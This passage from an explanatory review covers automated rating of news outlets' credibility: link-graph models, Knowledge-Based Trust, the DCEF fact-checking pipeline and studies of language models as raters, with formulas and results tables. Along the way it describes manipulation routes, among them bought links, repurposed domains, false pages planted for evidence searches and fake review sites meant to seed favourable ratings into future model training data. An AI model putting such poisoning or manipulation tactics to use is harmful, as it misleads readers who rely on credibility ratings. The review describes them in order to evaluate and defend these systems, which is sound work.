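News sites are a small part of the web, and a larger network could reach more obscure outlets. Science Feedback's *SCENT* starts with 24,118 expert-rated websites and adds 716,857 unrated ones, using 2.4 million links and 2.2 million pairs of websites that attract links from the same places. A graph neural network then predicts the ratings. It represents each website as a list of numbers, repeatedly updates that list with information from neighbouring websites, and learns from the rated websites how to combine this information.

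On rated websites kept out of training, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error could be larger for the other 717,000 websites. Science Feedback notes that experts tend to rate influential websites with many incoming links, so the test contains few of the websites with few links that make up much of the web.

*A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* (EPJ Data Science, 2026) predicted expert ratings from many properties of a website. Features based on PageRank reduced the error more than any others. Performance was moderate on held-out websites and high on independent datasets, possibly because those datasets contained clearer cases. The preprint reported an average error of 0.12.

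The largest test of links against text comes from Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CrediBench*. They built monthly maps of the web with at least 45 million websites and a billion links each, and saved text from the pages. They then predicted the combined expert score that Lin and colleagues had computed for 11,520 websites. The researchers trained on 60% of these, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. For December 2024 the average errors were:

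| Information used | Average error (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| None: the same score for every website | 0.167 |
| The EPJ Data Science model, with only those features that the map supplies | 0.145 |
| Links | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

Links and text each helped, and combining them worked better than using either alone, as in Baly's experiments. But guessing the average score for every website gives an average error of only 0.167, because most scores lie near the middle. The best model reduced this by about a third, to 0.107. That is still a large error for websites near a cut-off, and the model was wrong by more than 0.5 on at least one website.

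Kondrup and colleagues also report 85% accuracy at separating credible websites from non-credible ones. This is little evidence of how well the method works on news, because 98% of the 662,575 labels come from lists of phishing sites and their legitimate counterparts. Phishing sites differ from legitimate ones in ways that few news outlets do. *Machine learning approaches for phishing detection and cybersecurity awareness in digital infrastructure* found that phishing sites had an average PageRank of 1.9, compared with 4.5 for legitimate sites, and much newer addresses. When Kondrup's team trained a model only on the misinformation labels and tested it on the whole mixture, accuracy was 47%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

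The link maps also changed quickly, and only 19% of the links appeared in all three months from October to December 2024. When classifying websites as credible or not, a model that used only links fell from 73% accuracy in October to 48% in November, while one that also used text stayed at 81%. A link-based rating evidently needs regular updating, although part of the drop may have occurred because the links-only model started from random numbers for each website.

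### Bought links and bought histories

A publisher can create links to its own site or buy them. Selling links is an established business because they also raise a site's position in search results. Suppose someone sets up 100 empty websites, each with a single link to a hoax site that has no other incoming links. Under the PageRank formula, the hoax site's score becomes 1 + 0.85 × 100 = 86 times what it was. Search engines look for such schemes, but a researcher who computes PageRank from a raw copy of the web would have to filter out the artificial links.

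P-Reliability resists this attack because unrated websites with no incoming links score 0 and pass nothing on. It is more vulnerable to a single link from a good source. If a new hoax site buys one link from a reliable newspaper, and that link makes up 1% of the newspaper's links, the hoax site scores about 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The method classes it as reliable because its score is above 0. A higher cut-off would prevent this but would also reject small honest outlets that newspapers rarely cite. Burdisso's team did not test its methods against deliberate manipulation.

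I-Reliability has a different weakness. Part of a website's score depends on its own outgoing links, so a hoax site could raise its score just by linking to the same sites that reliable newspapers link to.

A publisher can also buy a web address that already has a history. The address keeps its age and many of its incoming links when it changes owners, even though the newsroom behind it may be new. At least two websites changed owners while the NELA team was collecting their articles.

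### Age, fame and political company

It is still unclear from these results whether outlet features measure credibility or only how established an outlet is. Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues suspect that their results partly reflect the lifespan of the websites. Being established is some evidence of credibility, since a newspaper that other newsrooms have cited for decades has had many chances to lose their trust. However, MBFC rated the Daily Mail's factual reporting "low", even though the paper is old, popular and much cited.

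Some scoring systems reward age and fame openly. *CRED-1* (2026) combines several signals, mainly the category that existing lists give a website, into a score from 0 to 1. Two of the signals are:

age score = min(1, age in years / 20)

popularity score = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(rank) / 6)

A website founded this year scores close to 0 for age and a twenty-year-old one scores 1, regardless of what they have published. The most popular website in the world scores 1 for popularity and the millionth scores 0. Each signal has a weight of 0.05, so together they can change the final score by at most 0.1. A classifier that learns its own weights has no such limit, and may give age or popularity as much weight as helps it predict the training labels.

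MBFC's credibility rating directly rewards an outlet's age and popularity, but Baly's and Sánchez-Cortés's teams used MBFC's factual reporting scale, which does not. A stronger test would compare reliable and unreliable outlets of the same age and popularity, but neither Burdisso's team nor Kondrup's reports such a comparison.

Links between outlets also reflect their politics. With the same network and methods, Sánchez-Cortés's team separated left-leaning from right-leaning outlets with a macro-F1 of 77.8%. If most of the known unreliable outlets lean one way, low scores will spread to others with similar politics, including accurate ones. The method does not use the content of articles, so an accurate outlet's reporting cannot correct the error.

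### Outlets without a history

A new website has no Wikipedia page, no followers and few incoming links. The 2020 system represented a missing Wikipedia page or Twitter account as a row of zeros, which makes every new outlet look like the obscure outlets in the training data. If most of those had low ratings, new outlets will get low ratings too.

Link networks often leave out such websites. Kondrup's team removed websites with fewer than three connections by default, and Burdisso's network covers only four months of news. Burdisso's team suggests giving absent outlets a score of 0 and treating that score as "unknown", which is more honest than guessing but doesn't help the user.

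Outlets that close can leave gaps in the link data. Williams, Carragher and Carley, in *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024), bought link data for the 11,520 websites that Lin and colleagues had scored, but could get no features for 193 of them, most of which appeared to be dead. An unreliable outlet can escape its record by closing and reopening under a new address, which a reputable newspaper has good reason not to do.

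Language models are also unlikely to help with a website founded after their training, since their training data can't include its reputation. The remaining evidence is the outlet's articles, which Eldifrawi and colleagues rate without any prior knowledge of the website, and whatever a search can find about the claims in those articles.

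## Checking articles against outside evidence

External validation can give two articles from the same outlet different ratings, which outlet features cannot do, and it can catch a false story written in a measured tone, which style features would miss. To rate an outlet, a system checks many of the outlet's articles or statements and combines the results. Most of the evidence comes from other websites, so the system also needs a way to decide which of those sites are reliable.

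### Knowledge-Based Trust

At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) estimated the truth of facts and the accuracy of sources together in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They define a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. Programs first extract statements from web pages, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The method then alternates between using the pages' accuracy to estimate which values are true and using those estimates to update the pages' accuracy.

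In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya. Every page starts with an accuracy A of 0.6, and there are n = 10 possible wrong values. Each page casts a vote for its value:

vote = ln(n × A / (1 − A)) = ln(10 × 0.6 / 0.4) = 2.7

USA gets 4 × 2.7 = 10.8 and Kenya gets 2 × 2.7 = 5.4. The other nine values get 0. The method converts these totals into probabilities:

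P(USA) = e^10.8 / (e^10.8 + e^5.4 + 9 × e^0) = 0.995

P(Kenya) comes to 0.004. The second step sets each page's accuracy to the average probability of the values it states. Suppose each page also states four other facts that are almost certainly right. Pages that state USA then get an accuracy of (0.995 + 4) / 5 = 0.999, and pages that state Kenya get (0.004 + 4) / 5 = 0.80. In the next round, a vote from a USA page counts for about 9 and a vote from a Kenya page for about 3.7, so one error reduces a page's influence on every other fact.

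The full method also estimates whether each page states the value that a program extracted from it, because extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages. In the Obama example, the programs extracted USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times, even though twice as many pages say USA.

Dong's team applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted statements and scored 5.6 million websites. The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. The researchers examined 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but the group was in the bottom half for accuracy. The method can therefore find accurate websites that few others link to.

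This method is less suited to news. The voting formula assumes that pages make their errors independently, but websites often copy one another. If three more pages had copied the false nationality at the start, five pages would have outvoted four and Kenya's probability would have been 0.94. The method also needs the types of fact to be defined in advance, such as nationality or date of birth. An outlet could get all of these right and still invent the events it reports. Some websites earned high scores from trivial facts. A Hindi film site, for example, did so by giving the language of its films as Hindi.

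### Outlets that side with true or false claims

Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2016), in *Credibility Assessment of Textual Claims on the Web*, took 4,856 claims written in ordinary sentences and rated by Snopes, 74% of them false, and searched Google for up to 30 articles about each. They first estimated an outlet's reliability from its PageRank and Alexa rank, but The Onion, a satirical site, had a PageRank of 7 out of 10. Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Truth Lies*, therefore replaced these measures with a record of which claims an outlet had supported. This assumes, as Baly and colleagues put it, that reliable outlets agree with true claims and disagree with false ones, while unreliable outlets mostly do the opposite.

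The 2017 system cuts each article into passages of up to four sentences and keeps those that share enough words with the claim. A classifier then estimates whether these passages support or refute it. The outlet's score is:

reliability = (articles supporting true claims + articles refuting false claims) / all its articles about rated claims

For example, an outlet that supports three true claims, refutes five false ones and repeats two false ones has a reliability of 8/10, or 0.8. An outlet absent from the training data gets 0.5. To judge a new claim, the system adds up the verdicts from all the articles it finds, weighting each by its outlet's reliability.

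Accuracy, averaged over true and false claims, was 82.0% with these reliability scores and 73.8% without them, so an outlet's record on past claims helped to judge new ones. The scores are rough, however. The classifier used to determine whether a passage supports a claim was right only 77% of the time, and the examples of unreliable websites include fox6now.com, a local television station's site, alongside The Onion. The scores also depend on the mix of true and false claims. An outlet that covered a typical sample of these claims and refuted every one would score 0.74, even though it had not distinguished true claims from false ones.

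Popat and colleagues removed Snopes pages from the search results but left in other debunking sites. One of these, thatsfake.com, was among the outlets their system rated most reliable. Some of the 82% could therefore come from the system finding answers that other fact-checkers had already published.

### DCEF, step by step

Eldifrawi and colleagues use a web search and a language model to check whole articles. Their 2026 system, the Domain Credibility Evaluation Framework (DCEF), receives an outlet's articles and their dates but not its name. It works in five steps:

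1. **Search.** It asks Google for information about each article.
2. **Judge.** Llama 3.3 compares the article with the search results and calls it factual, mixed or misleading. It makes three more judgements from the article alone: whether it is politically biased, whether it uses propaganda techniques and whether its title is deceptive.
3. **Weight.** Each article gets a weight that depends on its year.
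4. **Combine.** For each verdict, the system adds up the weights of the articles that received it and divides by the total weight of all articles.
5. **Rate.** A decision tree trained on MBFC's ratings converts these shares into low, medium or high credibility.

The weight in step 3 is:

weight = 1 / (year of the outlet's newest article − year of this article + 1)

This formula can make one recent article count for most of an outlet's score. The collection contains five articles from the website act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The newest gets a weight of 1, and each of the others gets 1 / (2025 − 2016 + 1) = 0.1. The weights total 1.4, so the 2025 article accounts for 1/1.4 = 0.71 of the outlet's score, compared with 0.2 under equal weights, and each older article accounts for 0.1/1.4 = 0.071. Llama labelled the 2025 article factual when the correct label was "mixed", and this error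 raised the outlet's rating from medium to high.

Favouring recent articles makes sense because outlets change, but the formula is crude. An article from December 2024 counts half as much as one from January 2025. If an outlet stopped publishing in 2016, its last articles still get full weight.

The researchers tested DCEF on the 300 outlets and 25,141 articles in their balanced collection. They trained it on four-fifths of the outlets and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. In a separate test, they held back 60 outlets whose articles all appeared after Llama 3.3's release. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.5 to rate outlets directly, an approach that other papers have studied.

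| Outlets | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | DCEF with time weights | 0.884 |
| All 300 | DCEF without time weights | 0.834 |
| All 300 | GPT-5.5, given up to five articles per outlet | 0.589 |
| 60 with newer articles | DCEF with time weights | 0.92 |
| 60 with newer articles | GPT-5.5, from its own knowledge | 0.557 |

The weighted share of factual articles was the most important feature in the decision tree, with 57% of the total importance. The share of articles without propaganda had 29%. Page design had none, and a ranking based on incoming links had less than 1%.

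### Other explanations for DCEF's scores

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is uneven. DCEF's decision tree could learn from 240 MBFC ratings where MBFC draws the line between low, medium and high. GPT-5.5 had no ratings to learn from, and the published prompt did not define the levels. MBFC's credibility rating also depends partly on traffic and press freedom, so GPT-5.5 could judge the journalism well and still choose a different level. A fairer test would train a decision tree on GPT-5.5's verdicts too.

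DCEF's lead was smaller against methods that had such training. Mujahid and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a language model's answers to questions about each outlet. On MBFC's factual reporting scale, their method reached 0.849 accuracy on the same collection, compared with 0.95 for DCEF's fact-checking features. For political bias, the accuracies were 0.89 and 0.92, respectively.

It is also unclear how much the time weights helped, because in the experiment on factual reporting the unweighted version used the number of articles with each verdict, while the weighted version used shares. For CBS Sports, the weights raised the share of factual articles only from 0.89 to 0.90, yet the predicted rating rose from "mostly factual" to "high". The switch from counts to shares may explain part of such changes. A comparison with equally weighted shares would isolate the effect of the time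 weights.

A more serious possibility is that the search results reveal the answer. Eldifrawi's team describes no filter on them. A search for an article could return a copy from the outlet's own website, which would agree with it, or pages about the outlet's reputation, including MBFC's rating. The team showed that Llama could not name the 60 outlets from their articles, but search results can contain the names. *MEDIAREF*, by contrast, excludes websites known to cite MBFC. Repeating the tests without such pages or copies of the article would show how much DCEF's accuracy depends on them.

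The team compared Llama's verdicts on 100 articles with those of three computer science students, and the factual verdicts correlated at 0.89. But the students also received reference evidence and had to treat it as trustworthy. Their agreement with Llama shows that it can compare an article with evidence, but the comparison didn't test whether the search finds the right evidence.

The result on newer articles is promising but rests on a small sample. DCEF misrated 5 of the 60 outlets, each by one level, which is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 82% to 96%. Only 30 of the outlets were new websites, and the rest were established outlets with new articles.

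As with Fox News, the full collection had only one article each from Twitchy and Facebook, and DCEF misrated both. The researchers recommend using more than eight recent articles, so DCEF cannot reliably rate a website that has just published its first story.

### When no evidence exists yet

A false story often spreads before anyone has published a correction, and for some false claims no direct counter-evidence ever appears. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers relied on evidence that contradicted the claim itself in only 20 cases (27%). In 49 cases they had to trace the claim to its source and show that the source was unreliable or did not support the claim.

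One false claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. No credible source would already have reported that making vaccines does not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it falsely assumed the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Searching for the claim's own words may not bring up that assumption.

True stories can also lack outside evidence. For example, a local newspaper may publish the only report of a council meeting. DCEF has no "cannot tell" verdict, and its definition of "mixed" includes unverifiable information, so it could mark down an accurate exclusive for lacking outside evidence, just as it would an invented story.

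Tests on old claims tend to hide this problem because fact-checkers have since published verdicts on them. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, one of the datasets that supplied articles for DCEF. For 69.7% of them, the search results contained evidence leaked from fact-checks. A BERT model given only the search results, without the claim, predicted the correct PolitiFact verdict 59% of the time when there was leaked evidence and 23% when the researchers had detected none.

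Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how later evidence affects a language model's accuracy on AVeriTeC, a dataset of fact-checked claims. The model reached 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence they could date to before the claim. They found no such evidence for 54% of the claims. About half of the 6.2-point difference came from hindsight, and the rest from having less evidence.

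Language models may also judge claims using outcomes memorised from their training data. When Lu and Setiawan hid the names in claims and gave the model no evidence, the share of true claims it identified correctly fell from 42% to 13%. Some of that drop could be because claims without names are harder to judge. But the share rose for an older model whose training data could not have included the outcomes, so memorisation probably explains part of the drop.

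Fact-checking systems can limit searches by date to keep out later information, as the one described in *ClaimCheck* (2025) does, but search engines apply these limits poorly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), Google's date filter let through important later information for 71% of 393 forecasting questions, and the answer itself for 41%. This happens partly because websites update old pages. The same weakness could have affected the test in which Popat and colleagues used date-limited searches to follow 439 new claims. They reported about 80% accuracy within five days of a claim's appearance.

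Stricter filtering may help. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) applies a date limit and removes more than 150 fact-checking sites. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of the evidence in the resulting dataset was newer than the claim, and that using this newer evidence made almost no difference to accuracy.

Researchers can reasonably use later evidence to rate an outlet's past work, because it shows which of the outlet's old stories were true. But the accuracy a system achieves with that evidence is a misleading guide to how well it will judge articles that have just been published.

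### Trusting the evidence

DCEF's prompt describes the search results to Llama as "trustworthy", but the system doesn't check whether they are. Glockner and colleagues inspected the evidence for 100 false claims in MultiFC for which their program had found no leak. For 40 of them, at least some of the evidence supported the claim, and in 35 of those cases that evidence was misinformation. An article that repeats a popular falsehood could therefore pass DCEF's check because other websites repeat it too. *MEDIAREF* warns that people could exploit this by publishing false pages for such systems to find.

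Another approach is to favour evidence from credible websites. *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (2025) includes a website's credibility in the score that decides which documents to keep. This should filter out many hoax sites, but it is circular if the aim is to rate outlets, because the system needs credibility ratings to choose the evidence it uses to produce them. If the first ratings favour established newsrooms, a new outlet that correctly contradicts them will look inaccurate.

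Knowledge-Based Trust and Popat's method reduce the circularity by using some outside knowledge. Knowledge-Based Trust got better results when Dong's team set the sources' initial accuracy using Freebase, a large database of facts, and Popat's team used Snopes's verdicts. Both methods depend on what those references cover. Professional fact-checkers prefer primary sources, such as the text of a law or the transcript of an interview. A system that prioritized these would depend less on other outlets' reputations, though it would still have to find the right document and interpret it.

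### The cost of checking

Checking evidence takes much more computation than counting words or links. DCEF's collection has an average of 84 articles per outlet, so rating one outlet takes an average of 84 searches and about 335 language-model judgements. Using nine recent articles reduces this to 9 searches and 36 judgements. This is still far faster than human checking, since a journalist can need a full day to verify a single claim, according to *MEDIAREF*.

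Commercial search services charge for access, so Eldifrawi's team collected results directly from Google. The team concedes that its fact-checking step is hard to reproduce because Google's results change. *MEDIAREF* offers a stored collection of 21,921 documents about 200 outlets, which researchers can search repeatedly at little cost and with the same results. Such a collection is useful for comparing systems, but it cannot contain evidence about events more recent than the collection itself.

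## Large language models as raters

A language model can also rate an outlet or article directly, without DCEF's searches and decision tree. Researchers have given the model an outlet's name and asked for a rating, shown it the text of an article, or asked it a list of questions about the outlet, much as a human rater works through written criteria. With only a name, the model has to answer from its training data. With an article, it may still draw on what that data contained about the outlet, so accurate ratings do not show how well it would rate an outlet too new to appear in the data.

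### Rating an outlet from its name

Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested nine models from 2024 on 7,523 news websites, using four models from OpenAI, three from Meta and two from Google. They identified each site only by its web address and requested a score from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high), or −1 if the model had no information about the site, with a short explanation. GPT-4o gave Reuters 1.0 and described it as well established and accurate. The other eight models scored it above 0.9.

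Each model rated a smaller share of the unpopular sites than of the popular ones, and only 3,077 of the sites (41%) got a rating from all nine models. Within each company's range, larger models returned −1 (no rating) more often. That was partly an advantage, because smaller models made more errors. Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand and found that models sometimes rated a site they had failed to identify or had confused with another. Five of the nine misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

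The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.50 with the combined expert scores that Lin and colleagues had computed. The lower figure is weaker evidence against the models than it looks because, as Hernandes and Corsi (2024) point out in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, correlations between the expert lists behind those scores range from 0.32 to 0.90.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.50 is more worrying, because it suggests that the models share many of their errors. If k raters each correlate at r with the experts and at c with one another, the average of their ratings correlates with the experts at about

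k × r / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

With k = 9, r = 0.50 and c = 0.79, this gives 0.55, so averaging nine models would be barely better than using one. If the models' errors were independent, c would be only 0.25 and the average would reach 0.87. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, and the models probably share much of that data.

Names seem to reveal political leaning better than credibility. Hernandes and Corsi asked a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to place 5,877 websites on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. GPT-4 abstained on about two-thirds of them. Where it gave a rating, the correlation with MBFC's bias ratings was 0.89 overall and 0.64 among the least popular quarter of sites.

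### Political skew

Yang and Menczer tested the credibility ratings for political skew on 2,683 sites whose audiences leaned towards one US party. They subtracted each site's expert score from the model's score and compared the differences for left- and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant skew, although Yang and Menczer attribute a liberal bias to all nine in their abstract.

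Assigning the models a political identity in the prompt changed their ratings. All nine favoured right-leaning sites when told they identified as Republicans, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when given a Democratic identity. With an Independent identity, five showed no significant skew, and all nine agreed with the experts slightly better than they did with no assigned identity. Averaging the ratings from all three identities worked about as well as using the Independent one alone.

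This method measures skew relative to the experts, whose neutrality is disputed. If conservative critics are right that expert ratings favour left-leaning outlets, these figures understate the models' skew. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares ratings of 47 outlets by Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B with survey answers from people in different political camps, as well as with expert ratings.

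A similar skew appears when models are given more than an outlet's name. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 outlets' homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, identified 85–97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also classed as unreliable about a third of the reliable outlets and about three-quarters of the outlets that MBFC rates as having medium credibility.

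All six models wrongly rated reliable outlets on the right as unreliable more often than those on the left or in the centre. Loru and colleagues attribute this to training data in which extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together, not to a partisan preference.

### Judgement or association

Loru and colleagues also repeated the test with only the web addresses. The F1 score of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78, but that of GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, so the homepage had helped GPT-4o mini very little. Calling every outlet reliable would give an F1 score of 0.68 for the reliable class, which makes all these scores less impressive.

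The researchers conclude that the models may reproduce associations from their training data instead of assessing what an outlet publishes. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification. They also asked the models for keywords to explain each verdict. "Local news" often accompanied a verdict of reliable, while "trump", "biden" and "deep state" accompanied verdicts of unreliable. The keywords are weaker evidence, because a model generates them along with the verdict and they may not have influenced it.

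The test with web addresses shows that models can get most of the score from an outlet's name alone. It does not show that they ignore a homepage when given one, since a homepage normally includes the name too. A more decisive experiment would give the models the homepage text with the name and anything else that identifies the outlet removed.

### Answering a checklist

In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) broke the rating into smaller questions. They gave a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 only the web address of each outlet and asked it 18 questions about the outlet. Seven were about the outlet's stance on public figures and countries, such as whether it was pro-Trump, five were about its stance on topics such as abortion and climate change, and six were about its factual reporting. The researchers turned the answers into weighted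 word counts and trained a support vector machine to predict whether MBFC rated an outlet's factual reporting low, mixed or high. They used four-fifths of their 4,192 rated outlets for training.

For comparison, models also rated outlets directly, without training on MBFC's labels. In one version, they received only the outlet's name. In another, they received the name with one article summary at a time, and the most common verdict across five articles became the rating.

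| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "high" | 57.1 | 33.3 |
| Name, GPT-3.5 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Name, Llama 3 70B | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Name and articles, GPT-3.5 | 58.0 | 57.7 |
| Name and articles, Llama 3 70B | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| Checklist answers from GPT-3.5, with a trained classifier | 80.6 | 74.4 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows average recall, which is the mean of the shares of low, mixed and high outlets that each method identified. This comparison is fairer because the tests used different mixtures of outlets. In the main test, 57% of outlets were rated high. The recall figures for the article test are consistent with a sample of 100 outlets split almost evenly among the three levels, which is harder for a method that does best on high-rated outlets. By average recall, the checklist's lead over the best article-based result shrinks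 from 12.6 points to 6.6.

Even this smaller lead does not show that the questions themselves helped, because only one of the two systems learned from MBFC's ratings (more than 3,000 of them). DCEF's comparison with GPT-5.5 has the same limitation.

For political bias, Mujahid and colleagues followed human raters more closely, asking about 16 policy areas from MBFC's methodology, such as taxes and gun rights, and including MBFC's definitions of left- and right-wing positions. A BERT model trained on the answers classified outlets as left, centre or right with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the best classifier trained on answers to the researchers' own questions. Llama 3 70B reached 87.4% when given only an outlet's name but 75.0% when also given articles, and the gap remains after allowing for the different mixtures of outlets. A single article often reveals little about an outlet's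 politics, and asking about one article at a time may have made the model rely less on what it could recall about the outlet.

The checklist method made more errors on less popular outlets and on those outside the United States, as one would expect if its answers depend on how much GPT-3.5's training data contained about each outlet.

A checklist can also guide a model that reads the outlet's work. Loru and colleagues built a system of agents, which are copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash that carry out separate steps with software tools. The agents chose five of six criteria, fetched the homepage and up to two articles, scored each criterion and gave a verdict. On 27 Italian-language outlets, they identified every unreliable one but had trouble recognising reliable ones. Fifty lay people who followed the same steps showed almost no agreement with NewsGuard.

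Both the agents and the lay people nearly always ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. But the agents that scored the criteria had only the outlet's own pages, so they could not check accuracy against outside evidence.

### Rating an article from its text

Verhoeven and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, on misinfo-general. They gave it roughly the first 400 words of each article and asked whether the article was reliable, with no labelled examples. Its MCC against the projected labels was 0.25. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that they had trained on such labels, reached 0.46 on a random split and 0.33 on articles from other years.

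DeBERTa was also much faster. Training and testing each version took about 12.5 hours on one graphics processor, while Llama took about 70 hours just to rate the collection. The researchers kept most of DeBERTa's weights fixed, so it might have scored even higher if they had trained more of them.

Stronger language models did better than Llama. The team tested two reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, on a separate subset of 28,000 articles. The subset contained two articles for each combination of outlet and topic, which limited the influence of the largest outlets.

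| Model | F1, unreliable | F1, reliable | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the labels | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The two reasoning models did better than DeBERTa on articles from unreliable outlets. On articles from reliable outlets, DeepSeek's model roughly matched DeBERTa, while Gemini did worse. Because the labels were projected from outlets to articles, part of the advantage could also come from recognising the outlet.

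### What the models may already know

Verhoeven and colleagues think these scores probably overstate how well the reasoning models would transfer. They found that the models' intermediate steps often referred to the reputations of people and outlets quoted in the articles. Masking an article's own outlet does not remove this information.

The models may also have learned in training how events turned out, since the articles end in 2022 and both reasoning models date from 2025. Lu and Setiawan saw signs of this problem with single claims.

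The language model's training data may also include the ratings themselves, since every outlet with an MBFC label has a public page that states its rating. When GPT-3.5 explained its checklist answers, it could have been paraphrasing these pages. Keeping the test outlets out of the classifier's training set does not solve this problem, because the language model that supplies the answers may have been trained on those outlets and their ratings.

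Language models can draw on decades of commentary when rating Reuters, but the reputation they have learned for an outlet can be wrong. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could set up fake review sites to plant good ratings in future training data.

A better test of transfer uses outlets founded after the model's training data end, and part of DCEF's comparison with GPT-5.5 does this. Researchers can also change only the outlet's name, or replace real outlets with invented ones.

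### Changing only the outlet's name

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of six news articles on neutral subjects and changed only the outlet named at the top. They used four reputable outlets and four tabloids, and tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025 that can read images. The models answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and the researchers computed

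score = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same articles an average score of +6.32 when they were attributed to The New York Times and −4.59 when they were attributed to the National Enquirer. These scores correspond to odds of about 556 to 1 in favour of "yes" and 98 to 1 against. The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with MBFC's ratings, but with so few outlets the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.00. The model ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, the reverse of MBFC's order.

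Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. They estimated the effects of the outlet and the sourcing with a regression:

score = b₀ + b₁ × outlet's reputation + b₂ × quality of sourcing

With both inputs on a common scale, the effect of reputation (b₁) was 2.92 and the effect of sourcing (b₂) was 1.62, so reputation counted about 1.8 times as much. The badly sourced version averaged +1.58 under reputable names, while the well-sourced version averaged −1.00 under the tabloids' names. Across the seven models, the effect of reputation ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 times that of sourcing, and it was the larger effect in five.

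This result is partly explained by the question, which was about the news source, since an outlet's reputation is a sensible basis for rating a source. The choice of outlets also matters, because The New York Times and the National Enquirer differ much more than most outlets that a working system would have to compare. The outlet's name still had an effect under five wordings of the question, but its size varied.

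Qwen2.5-VL-7B could distinguish the two versions when asked whether an article cited specific named sources. Its answers then depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet. A one-sentence instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's influence on the credibility score by 89%. This instruction may not work for every model. Liao and Cao cite a 2026 study of twelve language models by Khan and colleagues, in which preferences for certain sources persisted despite explicit instructions to disregard them.

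If the outlet's name strongly affects the ratings of a system meant to judge articles, the system is also vulnerable to manipulation. A hoaxer could put a false story under a copied masthead, and a rival could discredit a sound story by attributing it to a tabloid.

### Invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed remembered reputation by inventing both the sources and the facts. They gave 13 open models from 2024 and 2025 two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and asked which answer was right. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the answer shifted:

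preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

If naming the sources raises the probability of answer A from 0.5 to 0.7, the preference for A's source is 0.2. Each pair of tables appeared in both orders because models often favour an answer based on its position.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. A model can therefore rate an outlet that was absent from its training data by the kind of source it appears to be. Source type is a reasonable starting point for rating a real newspaper, but only their names marked the invented outlets as newspapers, and any hoax site could adopt a name that follows a familiar pattern such as "The … Herald".

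Models could reverse these preferences when information from a less credible source appeared more than once, so copying a false story might make it more persuasive to a model. Additional training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

The team also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference matched the direction of the one measured from their answers and was significantly stronger. In 38 comparisons, it was the opposite. A model's ratings are an imperfect guide to which sources it relies on when it answers questions. This is a reason to audit the outlets that AI search tools cite, as *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) does.

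## Why accuracy falls on new outlets

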